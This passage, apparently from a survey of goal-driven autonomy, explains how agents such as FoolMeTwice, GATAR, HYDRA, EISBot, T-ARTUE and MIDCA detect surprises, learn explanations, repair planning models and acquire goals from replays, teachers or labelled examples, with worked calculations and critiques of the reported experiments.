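A patch can remove any contradiction, so it has to be expensive or the agent would use it for every surprise. The program assigns these costs and prefers the history with the lowest total:

| Change to the history | Cost |
|---|:---:|
| Add or remove a known event, or change an assumption about the start | 1 |
| Abandon an event model the agent learned earlier | 5 |
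| Patch a contradiction with an unknown event | 10 |

With these values, the agent prefers an explanation with up to nine ordinary changes over one with a single patch. It may therefore explain a new kind of event as an unlikely series of familiar ones, and miss the chance to learn. It may also conclude that something unknown happened when a familiar explanation exists, because its search goes at most 50 changes deep. Molineaux and Aha leave reducing both kinds of error to future work. Searches in their experiments took up to ten minutes, which would be too slow for a ship under attack.

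### Finding the event's conditions

A patch identifies the effect of the unknown event but not its preconditions. To find those, FoolMeTwice uses a variant of FOIL, a program that the computer scientist Ross Quinlan published in 1990. FOIL starts with a very general rule and adds conditions one at a time until the rule no longer covers any counterexamples. To choose a condition, it computes the information gain:

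gain = t × [log₂(p₁ / (p₁ + n₁)) − log₂(p₀ / (p₀ + n₀))]

Here p₀ and n₀ are the numbers of positive and negative examples that the rule covers before adding the condition, and p₁ and n₁ are the numbers afterwards. The factor t is the number of positive examples that the rule still covers. A condition scores well if it excludes most of the negative examples and keeps most of the positive ones.

An invented example uses eight moments in Buttercup's walk. She began to sink right after four of them, the positive examples, but not after the other four. The rule starts with the condition that she isn't sinking yet, which holds in all eight.

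| Condition to add | Positive examples left | Negative examples left | Gain |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Buttercup is at some place L | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| L is sandy | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| L is under a tree | 3 | 1 | 1.75 |
| Westley is also at L | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| L is on a path | 1 | 3 | −1 |

The first condition seems useless, because Buttercup is always somewhere. But the rule can't require the place to be sandy until it has a name for the place, so FOIL has to add this condition before it can try the others. FoolMeTwice therefore allows conditions with zero gain, but it looks for rules with as few of them as possible. It never adds one with negative gain. Once FOIL adds "L is sandy", no negative examples remain and the rule is complete:

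```
IF    Buttercup is not sinking yet
AND   she is at a place L
AND   L is sandy
THEN  she starts to sink
```

The agent's task is harder than this example because it often can't tell which moment triggered the event. If Buttercup was on a path, then under a tree, then beside a stream before anyone saw her sinking, any of those places could be the cause. FoolMeTwice groups the candidate states for each patch into a bag. Together, the rules it learns must match at least one state in every bag and no state outside the bags. With a single bag, "beside a stream" may fit as well as "sandy". A second surprise far from any stream would favour "sandy".

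### Planning with a learned event

The agent adds the rule to its model as a new event, which its planner and DiscoverHistory can both use. The planner now predicts that Buttercup will sink if she takes a path across sand, so it can choose a different one.

If the agent again fails to explain the same fact, it deletes every event it has learned for that fact and learns new ones from all its data. The agent may also predict an event that doesn't happen. In that case DiscoverHistory can abandon the model for a penalty of 5 points, which is lower than the 10-point penalty for inventing a second event that cancels the first.

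Molineaux and Aha tested this in two simulated domains, each with one event missing from the agent's model. In Satellites, three satellites had to take five images, and photographing something too bright broke the camera's lens. Turning a satellite took 1 unit of time and repairing a lens took 10. In MudWorld, a robot crossed a six-by-six grid where each square had a 40% chance of being muddy, and mud halved its speed. The agent couldn't see the causes directly, but bright objects caused a flare when the satellite calibrated its camera, and the robot got a signal whenever it was next to mud.

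They compared FoolMeTwice with a version that didn't learn and one that had the complete model from the start. In each of ten repetitions, they tested on 25 scenarios before and after training on five others. After one training scenario, FoolMeTwice already needed significantly less simulated time to reach its goals. After five, it had made more than 90% of the possible improvement. Actual computing time didn't always fall, though. In Satellites, it rose at first because the early rules were slow to evaluate.

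Events were easy to learn in these tasks because each domain had only one unknown event, which always happened when its preconditions held. FoolMeTwice can't learn preconditions that depend on quantities, such as a speed above which a rudder sticks, and its results don't extend to the deliberate actions of others, such as a warship turning. Molineaux and Aha point out that programs that learn how the effects of actions vary with circumstances might also do well on these tasks. Such a program could learn that moving takes twice as long on mud without treating mud as an event.

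The agent also learns only from surprises it happens to run into. In *Towards Explainable NPCs* (2018), Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Aha designed an agent that would explore when it had no supervisor request it could plan for. It would count how often it had taken each action in the presence of each fact, then seek out the rare combinations. They had not yet tested the design.

### Choosing among stored explanations

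GATAR, which directs an underwater vehicle that clears mines from a shipping route, uses ten stored explanations instead of building new event models. Experts wrote them as general patterns with blanks for details such as the ship and the area. Each pattern contains a discrepancy, other facts that should accompany it, and a suspected cause. In one, the discrepancy is a mine in an area that should be clear, the accompanying fact is that the vehicle has already found another mine there, and the suspected cause is an enemy ship that laid mines in a circle.

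To retrieve explanations, GATAR compares the discrepancy with the one in each pattern and fills in the blanks. It keeps the pattern if the accompanying facts match as well. Often several patterns fit, so it chooses with Bayes' rule:

P(E | o) = P(E) × P(o | E) / Σ P(E′) × P(o | E′)

P(E) is the prior probability of explanation E, before the new observation o. The likelihood P(o | E) is the chance of seeing o if E is true. The sum in the denominator covers all the candidate explanations, so the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

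Suppose there are two possible explanations for the mines in the clear area. A fishing boat laying mines has a prior of 0.7, and an aircraft dropping them has a prior of 0.3. GATAR then finds that the mines lie in a straight line, which has a probability of 0.2 if a fishing boat laid them and 0.9 if an aircraft did.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
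| Fishing boat | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Aircraft | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.66 |

GATAR divides each product by the total, 0.41, to get the posterior. The aircraft is now the better explanation, although the fishing boat started out more than twice as likely.

The chosen explanation also gives GATAR new expectations, so later observations can test the explanation. In one mission, GATAR found a mine while travelling to the shipping route. It attributed the mine to a fishing vessel, adopted the goal of reporting the vessel, and expected to find no more mines there. When it found another, it dropped the explanation and the goal. It then attributed the mines to an aircraft and expected the remaining ones to lie in a straight line.

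People supplied the patterns, the priors and the evidence probabilities, and GATAR doesn't store new explanations. It learns from its own experience only which stored explanation fits the current mission.

GATAR's designers compared it with an agent that picked a matching explanation at random. They measured how many ships got through the route when three groups of three tried to pass. In the first test, an aircraft had laid all the mines in lines. GATAR did better whenever the first group started more than 0.25 minutes after the agent. With a delay of 1.25 minutes, every ship survived with GATAR. Even with a delay of 2.5 minutes, the random agent had not cleared the route.

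In the second test, an enemy ship had laid some of the mines in a circle. GATAR first searched that area in a line, because the earlier mines had been in lines, and switched to a thorough search when the new mines didn't fit that pattern. With a delay of 0.25 minutes, it lost every ship, while the random agent saved one ship in two of its five runs. GATAR did better when the delay was longer than 0.75 minutes.

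Random selection is a weak baseline. Comparing GATAR with an agent that always used the explanation with the highest prior would show how much the updating contributes, and comparing it with one that always searched thoroughly would show whether GATAR needs explanations here at all. GATAR also commits to one explanation at a time, which is wrong if an aircraft and a ship have both laid mines in the same place.

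### Learning when an explanation applies

An agent can learn these probabilities by acting on an explanation and seeing whether the response works. Finestrali and Muñoz-Avila (2013), in *Case-Based Learning of Applicability Conditions for Stochastic Explanations*, tried this in Wargus. Their agent's goals all have the form "kill that enemy unit with this unit of ours", and a discrepancy is an attack that fails. It has three possible explanations, each with its own response:

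- the attacker was not upgraded, so attack with the upgraded version of the same unit;
- the attacker was the wrong type, so attack with a better one;
- the target has an environmental advantage, such as trees around it, so attack with a flying or long-range unit.

When an attack fails, the agent looks for a similar failure in its case base, comparing the distance between the units, their health and their types. If it finds a case with a similarity of at least 0.7, it uses that case's stored probabilities. Otherwise it stores a new case that gives each explanation a probability of one third. It then draws an explanation at random according to those probabilities and tries the corresponding response. Success raises that explanation's probability and failure lowers it.

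The probability is the explanation's success rate, adjusted for streaks. Each further success in a row adds 0.12, but each further failure in a row subtracts only 0.01. The agent therefore gains confidence in an explanation much faster than it loses it.

Finestrali and Muñoz-Avila called this a stochastic explanation. They compared an agent that used it with a greedy agent, which always chose the most probable explanation, and with an agent that ignored the probabilities. In each test, they ran 50 rounds, changed the scenario without telling the agent, and ran 50 more. In one test, the enemy's paladin, an upgraded knight, first stood among trees, so the agent had to attack with griffins, which can fly. They then removed the trees and the griffins, so the agent had to use its own paladins.

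In all three tests, the greedy agent made fewer wrong choices before the change, but the stochastic agent made fewer after it. The greedy agent is slow to adapt because it takes many failures to offset a long run of successes. If an explanation has been right 40 times in a row, it must fail 81 times before its success rate falls below one third, the starting rate of an untried alternative. The stochastic agent draws at random, so it tries the alternatives sooner, but it also tries them when nothing has changed. Which method is better depends on how often the environment changes.

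A second version of the agent also used its record of failures before choosing a goal. It checked whether similar pairs of units had often led to discrepancies and, if so, picked the attacker with the best record against that target. This substantially reduced the number of discrepancies in all three scenarios.

The explanations in this agent are little more than labels. It doesn't check for trees before it attributes a failure to the environment, and people decided in advance which response goes with each label. The agent learns which of three responses works after a given kind of failure.

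### Repairing the planning model

A surprise may also mean that the agent's planning model is out of date. Parashar, Goel and colleagues, in *Towards life-long adaptive agents* (2018), give the example of a Minecraft agent that has a working plan for fetching a gold block from the next room. Someone then replaces the open door with a glass wall. The agent's model doesn't include glass, so its planner can't handle the wall.

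The agent has a metareasoner, a layer that monitors the agent's planning. It stores three-dimensional maps of the surroundings from the last successful run and compares them with what the agent's laser scanner detects now. When they differ, the metareasoner takes the conditions required by the remaining steps of the old plan and gives them as goals to a Q-learner, which experiments until it can reach one of them. Every action carries a penalty of 1, reduced by a random amount of up to 0.5 if the action makes the surroundings more like the old map. This encourages the agent to remove the glass. The learned policy then becomes a new method in the planner's library.

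A Q-learner that had to learn the whole route to the gold never succeeded in 1,000 attempts. Parashar and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a can from behind some cubes. With the metareasoner, the arm began to succeed consistently about 750 episodes sooner than a learner without the discounts. It also found the shortest sequence of moves, while the other learner was still far from it after 3,000 episodes. The approach assumes perfect sensors, since a difference in a single map cell counts as a discrepancy, and it covers only changes that add objects. The agent learns a way through the glass without explaining what glass is, so what it learns may not help when it meets glass somewhere else.

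HYDRA, an agent for environments that change after deployment, looks for the change in its model that would account for what it saw. It plans with PDDL+, a language that can describe events and continuous processes as well as actions. Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*, describe three monitors. One looks for unknown types of object, one compares rewards with a neural network's predictions, and one simulates the plan and compares the result with what happened:

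C = (1/n) Σ γⁱ × ‖observed stateᵢ − predicted stateᵢ‖

C is the inconsistency score over n states, and the bars stand for the distance between two states. γ is a discount factor, as in Q-learning, and here it gives later states less weight because small measurement errors build up over time. With γ = 0.9, an error at the first step counts about seven times as much as the same error at the twentieth.

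If C is above a threshold, HYDRA searches for a repair. It changes a number in the model by a fixed amount, for example by making gravity stronger, and simulates the old plan again. It keeps trying combinations of changes, guided by their scores, until the prediction is close enough to what the agent observed. The search needs only a recording of what happened, so the agent doesn't have to try each possibility in the real environment.

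People still choose the threshold and the numbers HYDRA may change. The threshold is 0.009 for a pole-balancing task, where the model is accurate, and 10 on a different scale for a version of Angry Birds, where it isn't. The search can't identify wind as the cause if the model doesn't include wind, whereas FoolMeTwice can add an event nobody described. HYDRA's designers also assume that each trial has at most one change, which happens between episodes and lasts. They borrow this from fault diagnosis, where two independent faults at once are much rarer than one.

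In *Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models* (2023), Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues tested the repair method on CartPole, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright for 200 steps. At the seventh episode, they changed the pole's length together with either gravity or the mass of the cart. The repairing agent returned to its best performance in about 20 episodes. Two deep Q-learning agents, which estimate Q-values with a neural network, had a larger drop in performance, whether or not they kept learning. The results are averages over only five trials.

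A designer can read HYDRA's repairs, but the repairs may still be wrong. Piotrowski and colleagues print two examples, one that lengthens the pole by 0.3 and one that raises gravity by 1. Each repair changes one number, although each of their tests changed two. Changing one number can partly compensate for leaving the other alone because how fast a tilted pole falls depends largely on gravity divided by length. This ratio is 9.8/0.5 = 19.6 in the standard version of CartPole, and the test with a length of 1.1 and a gravity of 12 lowers it to 10.9. Lengthening the pole by 0.3 without changing gravity lowers it to 12.3, which is most of that drop. A model with the wrong gravity may be good enough for balancing the pole, but it would mispredict how fast a dropped object falls.

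HYDRA also depends on how well its designers can describe the domain. In *Heuristic Search For Physics-Based Problems* (2023), it passed more of the simple Angry Birds levels than the other agents but fewer of the complex ones.

### Repairs under uncertainty

HYDRA adopts the best repair it finds and plans as if that repair were correct. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (2026) proposes keeping several candidate repairs and accounting for the remaining uncertainty when choosing an action. For example, if either kelp or a tidal current could have slowed the convoy, the agent can avoid both by taking a deep-water route at slack tide, without finding out which explanation is right.

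Other recent agents write their models as computer programs, so a repair can change the structure of the model as well as its numbers. The robot agent in *EMPIRIC* (2026) lists the outcomes it expects from each step. If it expects two glued blocks to rise together and they separate, something is wrong with its model of the glue. It can then revise the plan, run an experiment, update its estimates or rewrite part of its simulator. Experiments and the task draw on the same limited supply of steps, so the agent has to decide whether more information is worth the steps needed to get it.

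*Tycho* (2026) presents an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. In one game, a piece disappeared in a way the agent's program didn't predict. The agent added the missing rule, checked that the program now reproduced all 168 recorded moves, and used it to plan. Checking the whole record helps catch a new rule that fits the latest surprise but gets earlier events wrong. In another game, building such a program did more harm than good.

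The Minecraft agent in *MineEvolve* (2026) stores remedies instead of causes. If it keeps moving around near a block without collecting anything, it classifies this as a navigation failure. The remedy is to stop repeating the same path and either clear the way or take another route. If it can't make a tool because there is no crafting table, it adds a step to get one.

### When an explanation changes the goal

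LGDA maps each discrepancy directly to a goal without explaining it first. An explanation is more useful when different causes require different goals and the agent can reliably tell those causes apart.

For example, suppose the convoy meets an unknown contact that is a fishing boat 70% of the time and a warship 30% of the time. Continuing the delivery scores 10 if the contact is a fishing boat and −20 if it is a warship. Stopping to identify it scores 7 if it is a fishing boat and 5 if it is a warship. The table shows the average score of several approaches, before subtracting any penalty for explaining.

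| What the agent does | Average value |
|---|:---:|
| Always continues | 1.0 |
| Always identifies the contact | 6.4 |
| Explains correctly every time, then picks the better goal | 8.5 |
| Explains correctly 80% of the time | 6.6 |
| Explains correctly 75% of the time | 6.1 |

An agent like LGDA can learn from reward that identifying is the better goal on average, so it gets 6.4 without knowing anything about causes. A perfect explanation adds 2.1. If the agent acts on a single explanation, that explanation has to be right more than 78% of the time for the agent to gain anything. If it keeps the probabilities of the possible explanations instead, it can ignore a weak explanation and identify the contact anyway, so it still gets at least 6.4 as long as its probabilities are accurate. In either case, explaining isn't worthwhile if the lost time reduces reward by more than 2.1. If identifying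 were the better goal for both kinds of ship, the agent wouldn't need an explanation to choose it.

The Wargus experiments fit this pattern. LGDA's unit counts worked well on maps without obstacles, where the agent could get most of the information it needed from the state of the two armies. When Finestrali and Muñoz-Avila put trees around the target, the same failed attack could require either an upgraded unit or a flying one.

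An agent without explanations could make that distinction too if its state included the trees, but this becomes impractical when there are many clues. Ten yes-or-no clues have 1,024 combinations, and an agent that learns a goal for each would need experience of nearly all of them. An agent that instead infers which of four causes is responsible needs a prior and a goal for each cause, plus 40 likelihoods, assuming the clues are independent once the cause is known. Explanations also make some changes easier to handle. If warships become more common, for example, the agent only has to update its priors.

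Explanations can also help an agent anticipate problems, even when its goals don't change. FoolMeTwice kept the same goals throughout but saved time because its planner could avoid mud and bright objects. EISBot's explanations are predictions of what its opponent will do, so it can prepare. By contrast, a direct mapping from discrepancies to goals is used only after something has gone wrong.

The experiments described here don't settle how much explanations improve the choice of goal. Molineaux and Aha measured how efficiently agents reached fixed goals. GATAR's opponent also used explanations, though badly chosen ones. In the Wargus tests, all three agents had the same explanations and differed only in how they picked one. A direct test would compare two agents that learn from the same experience and see the same evidence, with one learning causes and the other learning goals directly.

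Requiring an explanation can also stop an agent from responding. According to Finestrali and Muñoz-Avila, ARTUE discards a discrepancy if it can't explain it, so it may ignore the most unfamiliar events. When its search for an explanation fails, an agent could instead fall back on a direct mapping or a cautious default, such as holding the convoy in place.

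## Learning goals from experts and teachers

An agent that has detected a discrepancy, and perhaps explained it, still needs a goal. The most direct source is a person who knows what to do, and the methods differ in how much work that person must do. EISBot learned from recordings of StarCraft games. T-ARTUE asks a teacher questions while it works. MIDCA, an agent that builds towers out of blocks, needs someone to write sample situations in advance and mark the right and wrong goals for each.

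### EISBot with hand-written rules

In StarCraft, players gather resources, construct buildings and train armies in real time until one has destroyed the others. Each player sees only the parts of the map near their own units. *Applying Goal-Driven Autonomy to StarCraft* (Weber, Mateas and Jhala, 2010) describes a version of EISBot whose designers wrote the knowledge for every GDA step by hand. This agent reacts to five kinds of discrepancy: a new type of enemy unit, a new type of enemy building, a new enemy base, an attack, and a shift in the balance of forces. It has seven possible explanations and four types of goal: carry out a strategy, expand, attack or retreat.

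Simple rules connect these lists. For example, if the agent sees a lurker egg, which hatches into a unit that can hide itself, it concludes that the opponent is producing cloaked units. Another rule turns that explanation into the goal of building units that can detect them. One explanation can also lead to two goals. When the agent has the stronger army, it attacks and builds a new base at the same time, because it can pursue a tactical and an economic goal in parallel.

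Weber and colleagues ran EISBot in 300 games against StarCraft's built-in AI, 20 against each of the three factions on each of five maps, and it won 73% of them. The built-in AI is an easy opponent for an agent that can change its goals, because it picks a script at the start, attacks in waves and never retreats. EISBot's highest win rate, 86%, was against the faction that has only one script.

EISBot then played 100 games against people on a competitive ladder, a server that ranks players by points. It won 37 and finished above 48% of the players. The ranking makes the agent look stronger than its record does, because someone who plays often can climb such a ladder while losing most of their games. Players start with 1,000 points and EISBot ended with 1,182, so its average win must have added at least 1.7 times as many points as its average loss took away.

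Two players beat EISBot and then lost to it in the next game, which Weber and colleagues saw as evidence that the agent adapted. But any agent that wins 37% of its games would sometimes win after a loss. EISBot also had only five strategies and couldn't add more. The researchers suggested learning goals from demonstrations, and a later version of EISBot did so.

### Goals from recorded games

A program can convert a saved StarCraft replay into a demonstration trace, which lists the states a player passed through in order. The trace doesn't include the player's goals, so some programs that learn from traces require the player to review the recording and mark the purpose of each action. Weber's project web page, *EISBot*, describes how to avoid this step by treating a state the player reached later as the goal the player was pursuing earlier. This gives almost every moment in a replay a goal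 without manual labeling.

To formulate a goal, the agent goes through four steps:

1. It describes the current situation as a list of numbers, s.
2. It finds the stored state q that is nearest to s.
3. It looks n steps further along the same trace, to the state q′.
4. It adds the change between those two states to its own state.

As a formula, the goal is

g = s + (q′ − q)

In Weber's example, the look-ahead n is 2 and the current state s is (3, 0, 1, 1). The designer decides what the numbers count, for example factories, airfields, thousands of minerals mined so far, and bases. The trace has four states, and the table gives each state's straight-line distance from s.

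| State in the trace | Distance from s |
|---|:---:|
| (2, 0, 0.5, 1) | 1.12 |
| (3, 0, 0.7, 1) | 0.30 |
| (4, 1, 0.9, 1) | 1.42 |
| (4, 1, 1.1, 2) | 1.73 |

The second state is closest to the current one. Two steps later, the player had reached (4, 1, 1.1, 2), a change of (1, 1, 0.4, 1). Adding this change to the current state gives the goal (4, 1, 1.4, 2), so the agent should build a factory, an airfield and a second base, and mine another 400 minerals.

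The agent copies the change instead of the player's later state because its own state rarely matches the recorded one exactly. Here it has already mined 300 more minerals than the player had at the matching moment. If it took q′ as the goal, it would aim for a total of 1,100 minerals, only 100 more than it has. With a bigger head start, it might adopt a goal it had already achieved. Adding an old change to a new state can also produce a goal that no recorded player ever had, which matters for predicting the agent.

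The choice of units affects which state is nearest. If the third number counted hundreds of minerals instead of thousands, the third state would be nearest, at a distance of 1.73 compared with 3.00 for the second. The recording ends one step after the third state, so with a look-ahead of 2 the agent couldn't use that state. With a short look-ahead, the agent gets goals it can reach soon but may miss what the player was building up to. A long one commits the agent to what worked against the player's opponent, and its own opponent may be doing something different by then.

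The method also assumes that players wanted whatever happened to them. If a recorded player lost three factories in a raid between q and q′, the agent gets the goal of having three fewer factories, and if it has only two, the goal is to have minus one. A designer can prevent this by counting everything a player has produced, including what the enemy has since destroyed, because such totals never fall. The totals still reflect players' mistakes, so an agent that learns from the games of losing players will copy the decisions that lost those games unless somebody filters the recordings first.

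### Predicting the opponent

EISBot uses the same method to model its opponent. It takes what it knows of the enemy's forces, finds a recorded player in a similar position, and adds what that player did next. This predicts what the opponent will have a little later in the game.

In an invented example, the agent knows of six enemy soldiers, two factories and no buildings that allow cloaking, written as (6, 2, 0). The nearest recorded player went from (5, 2, 0) to (8, 2, 1). Adding that change of (3, 0, 1) to the known counts gives a prediction of (9, 2, 1), so the agent should expect cloaked units soon.

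This prediction is an expectation because the agent can compare it with what its scouts find later. If they find a third factory and nothing that allows cloaking, the agent has a discrepancy. The prediction is also an explanation because it accounts for the observed soldiers and factories as steps in a plan. *Learning from Demonstration for Goal-Driven Autonomy* calls this intent recognition.

The hand-written agent could also conclude that its opponent was producing cloaked units, but only after it had seen a sign of them, such as a lurker egg. An agent that predicts cloaked units can start building detectors before any sign appears. However, the prediction doesn't include the reason for the opponent's plan, so the agent can't tell whether the opponent is following a standard opening or responding to the agent's own army. An opponent who is responding might change plans if the agent changed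 its army.

The agent also needs information about what the opponent has now, most of which is out of sight. Weber describes a model that tracks each enemy unit the agent has seen and estimates where it is after it disappears from view. The researchers can use replays here too, to compare the model's estimates with the units' actual positions. But tracking can't help with a building the agent has never seen, so an opponent who hides one well can still cause a wrong prediction.

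*Learning from Demonstration for Goal-Driven Autonomy* reports that adding the GDA cycle greatly improved the agent's win rate, which is evidence that the agent benefits from monitoring and changing its strategy during a game. The hand-written agent's 73% win rate doesn't show whether replays supply better knowledge than designers do, because EISBot gained other components in the meantime, including the tracking model. The Expressive Intelligence Studio's *Integrating Learning in a Multi-Scale Agent*, which summarizes Weber's dissertation, says the finished agent plays like a competitive amateur, a description that would also fit an agent ranked above 48% of ladder players. The clearer benefit of learning from replays is that it reduced the amount of knowledge people had to write.

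### Asking a teacher

Learning from recordings requires many recordings of experts performing the task, in a form the agent can read. T-ARTUE, which Powell and colleagues developed from ARTUE, instead starts with an empty case base and fills it with a teacher's answers. Each case stores a situation, a goal and the goal's intensity, a measure of importance also used in ARTUE's principles.

The agent can ask the teacher two kinds of question. It can describe the current state, list the types of goal its planner accepts, and ask for a goal. At the first signs of a storm, for example, the teacher might reply that ship 1 should be in shelter. Once the agent has several cases with the same goal, it can instead propose rules, such as "if there are signs of a storm, ship 1 should be in shelter", and ask which are right. The teacher can also review the agent's decisions after a run and correct them.

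Many programs that learn by asking can choose the example that would teach them the most, but T-ARTUE can ask only about its current situation because it cannot predict which situations will come later.

The agent finds the stored case that best matches the situation, then asks a question with a probability of 1 minus the match score. The score also accounts for intensity, so that an urgent goal from a poor match doesn't override an ordinary goal from a close one. If the best score is 0.9, the agent asks 10% of the time and otherwise adopts the stored goal. If the best score is 0.3, it asks 70% of the time and acts on a case that hardly fits the other 30%. A designer could instead have the agent always ask below some fixed score, but then it would never check its choices above that score.

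### From answers to rules

Each answer covers one situation, and many of the facts that describe it will have changed by the next storm. Before adjusting for intensity, T-ARTUE computes similarity as

similarity = (total weight of the case's facts that hold now) / (total weight of all the case's facts)

and every weight starts at 1. Suppose a storm case has 50 facts. In the next storm, the storm signs and nine other facts match, so the case scores 10/50 = 0.2. Another case, in which the teacher told the ship to carry on with its cargo in calm weather, happens to match on 15 of its 50 facts and scores 0.3. Unless the agent asks, it will sail into the storm.

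To find out which facts matter, T-ARTUE compares cases that have the same goal. It uses Apriori, a 1994 algorithm for finding items that often occur together. The agent first looks for single facts that appear in at least three cases, then combines these into pairs, the pairs into triples, and so on. It keeps a set only if at least three cases contain all of it. The largest sets become the conditions of the rules it proposes to the teacher.

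Such rules can easily include coincidences. If there are 50 irrelevant facts and each is true half the time, about six will be true in all of the first three storm cases (50 × ½³ = 6.25). The proposed rule would then require the storm signs and about six coincidental facts, such as the position of a helicopter. The teacher has to notice these extra conditions, which takes more care than naming a goal.

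When the teacher confirms some of the rules, T-ARTUE finds the cases that match them and moves each fact's weight in those cases towards the probability that the fact appears in the confirmed rules. Facts that appear in none of these rules end up with very little weight. Say the storm signs keep a weight of 1 and the other 49 facts drop to 0.02. In the second storm, the case now scores (1 + 9 × 0.02) / (1 + 49 × 0.02) = 0.60, twice the calm-weather case's score. If the teacher rejects all the rules, the agent asks for a goal and stores a new case.

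The teacher corrects errors that the agent can't detect by itself. In one of Powell and colleagues' examples, the agent has to rescue a ship and then sail to its destination, but it doesn't recognize that the rescue is over. The teacher gives it the right goal for that moment. The agent then creates rules from the differences between this situation and the case it had used, and changes the weights. In another example, the agent correctly seeks shelter, but bases that choice partly on a helicopter's position. The teacher can tell it that only the storm signs matter.

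### How much teaching T-ARTUE needed

Powell and colleagues trained T-ARTUE in two scenarios. In Sub Hunt, it had to deal with a ship in distress, submarines and mines, and in Iceberg, with a storm and a sinking ship. They trained it for 30 runs in each scenario and repeated the whole training ten times. They measured performance as a percentage of what ARTUE achieved with its hand-written principles. When the teacher corrected every mistake, T-ARTUE reached 90% of ARTUE's level after 5 runs in Sub Hunt and 15 in Iceberg, and stayed there.

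During training, the agent asked an average of 26.9 questions in Sub Hunt and 11.2 in Iceberg. In Iceberg, 90% of the questions came in the first ten runs, so it asked only about one more in the last twenty. In Sub Hunt, it kept asking throughout, although it learned this scenario faster. Powell and colleagues left the reason to future research. Submarines and mines may appear in so many arrangements that even the right case rarely looks very similar to the current situation. The agent would then ask many questions it could have answered correctly, because its similarity score measures how familiar a situation is, not how likely the agent is to choose the wrong goal.

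The researchers also varied the probability that the teacher would notice and correct a mistake (0%, 20%, 60% and 100%). The agent took longer to learn with fewer corrections, but it reached a similar level as long as it received some. With none, it sometimes failed catastrophically because it made a wrong assumption early on that its questions could never correct. This is a weakness of asking only about unfamiliar situations. Once the agent has learned the wrong goal for a situation, it finds a close match the next time and probably won't ask.

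The teachers in these experiments were scripts, so they didn't get tired or misread a proposed rule, as people might. A person who approved a rule that held only by coincidence early in training could cause the kind of error that the agent's questions don't correct. The question counts also leave out the corrections, so the total amount of teaching was larger than the counts show.

A more basic limitation is that a script can give the right goals only if its author already knows them, so the experiments show that T-ARTUE can acquire knowledge that somebody has already put into a program. The stronger reason to use a teacher is that experts may recognize the right goal in a situation even if they couldn't have written a rule for it, but testing this would require human experts.

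### Learning from labelled situations

*Goal-Driven Autonomy for Cognitive Systems* (Paisner, Cox and colleagues, 2014) describes MIDCA, which can learn its goals before it starts work. People give it a set of situations, each with correct and incorrect goals. From these it learns a TF-tree, a structure that Maynord, Cox, Paisner and Perlis presented in 2013.

A TF-tree combines two learning programs. Tilde produces a decision tree, which sorts situations through a series of yes-or-no tests. Each branch ends in a rule from FOIL, the program that FoolMeTwice adapted to find the conditions of unknown events. The agent fills the blanks in the rule with different objects until the rule holds, then adopts the corresponding goal. If no combination works, it formulates no goal.

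MIDCA cycles through three arrangements of blocks to build "houses", which are towers of square blocks with a triangular block on top. In one arrangement, the triangle D is on the table and clear, meaning that nothing is on top of it. The tree tests whether there is a clear object on the table and whether that object is a triangle. D passes both tests, so the agent reaches a rule that needs a clear square. Square C is clear, so the goal is to put D on C.

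A second tree produces the goal of putting out a fire. The tree needed only four labelled examples because its rule can apply to any burning block. EISBot's lists of counts couldn't support a goal like this, since the number of burning blocks doesn't identify which block to put out.

Labelling becomes harder as the world becomes more complicated. Paisner and colleagues say that TF-trees can be perfect or nearly perfect in simple worlds, but that even a minor change in the world requires new examples and a new tree. Finding objects that fit a rule also takes longer when the world contains more objects. Three blanks can be filled with different objects in 24 ways in a world of four objects, and in 117,600 ways in a world of fifty.

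### Putting out fires or arresting the arsonist

Paisner and colleagues compared this learned mapping with a system that also explains why fires start. In their test, a hidden arsonist had a 40% chance of setting fire to a block at each step. Each agent had 1,000 steps to build towers and earned a point for every block in a finished tower that wasn't burning. One agent followed a fixed list of building goals and ignored the fires. Another used TF-trees to choose its building goals and to put out fires.

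The third agent used the same trees together with XPLAIN, a program with hand-written explanation patterns. In XPLAIN's pattern for this case, a block burns because an arsonist lit it. Removing either the arsonist or the device used to light the fire would prevent more fires. The agent adopted the goal of arresting the arsonist.

| Agent | Score | Improvement over ignoring fires |
|---|:---:|:---:|
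| Ignores fires | about 238 | |
| Puts out fires | 367 | 54% |
| Also arrests the arsonist | 584 | 145% |

Paisner and colleagues report the last improvement as 245.4%, but 584 is 245.4% of the lowest score, so the improvement is 145.4%. The agent that ignored fires completed the most towers, but most were burning when it finished.

The difference between scores of 367 and 584 is about what one would expect from the time spent fighting fires. The arsonist has a 40% chance of starting a fire at each step, so it starts roughly 400 fires in 1,000 steps, and putting out each one takes an action. This leaves the agent about 600 actions for building, or 60% of what it would have after an early arrest, and the fire-fighting agent's score was 63% of the other's. If the arsonist started fires on only 5% of steps, fire-fighting would take about 5% of the agent's time, and an arrest would make much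 less difference.

The result also depends on what people put into each system. XPLAIN's designers gave it a pattern for arson, and arson caused every fire in the test. If the people labelling the fire examples had marked "arrest the arsonist" as the right goal, a TF-tree could have learned to choose it without explaining the fires. It would need an explanation only if some fires had other causes, such as lightning, and the state didn't show the cause.

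### Cost and coverage

Where people already record what they do, recordings require the least work from experts. The designer still has to choose what to count and how to scale it. Recordings show the situations that experts get into, and a weaker player will often be in worse situations. A strong StarCraft player may rarely lose half an army in the first few minutes, so there may be few recordings of how to recover from that.

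T-ARTUE's questions are only about situations the agent has reached, so the teacher doesn't spend time on ones that never come up. But the teacher has to be available during the run and watch for mistakes afterwards. An expert who writes labelled examples doesn't have to supervise the agent after training, but has to anticipate the situations, much as a rule writer does. The expert can let the program find the general conditions.

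| Source of goals | What people provide | What the agent does in a new kind of situation |
|---|---|---|
| Rules (2010 EISBot) | Every rule | Keeps its current goals if no rule applies |
| Recordings (later EISBot) | Replays, and a choice of what to count | Copies a change from the nearest recorded state, however distant |
| Teacher (T-ARTUE) | Answers and corrections | Often asks if no case matches well, and otherwise uses the best match |
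| Labelled situations (MIDCA) | Right and wrong goals for each example | Follows the tree to a rule, which may give a goal or none |

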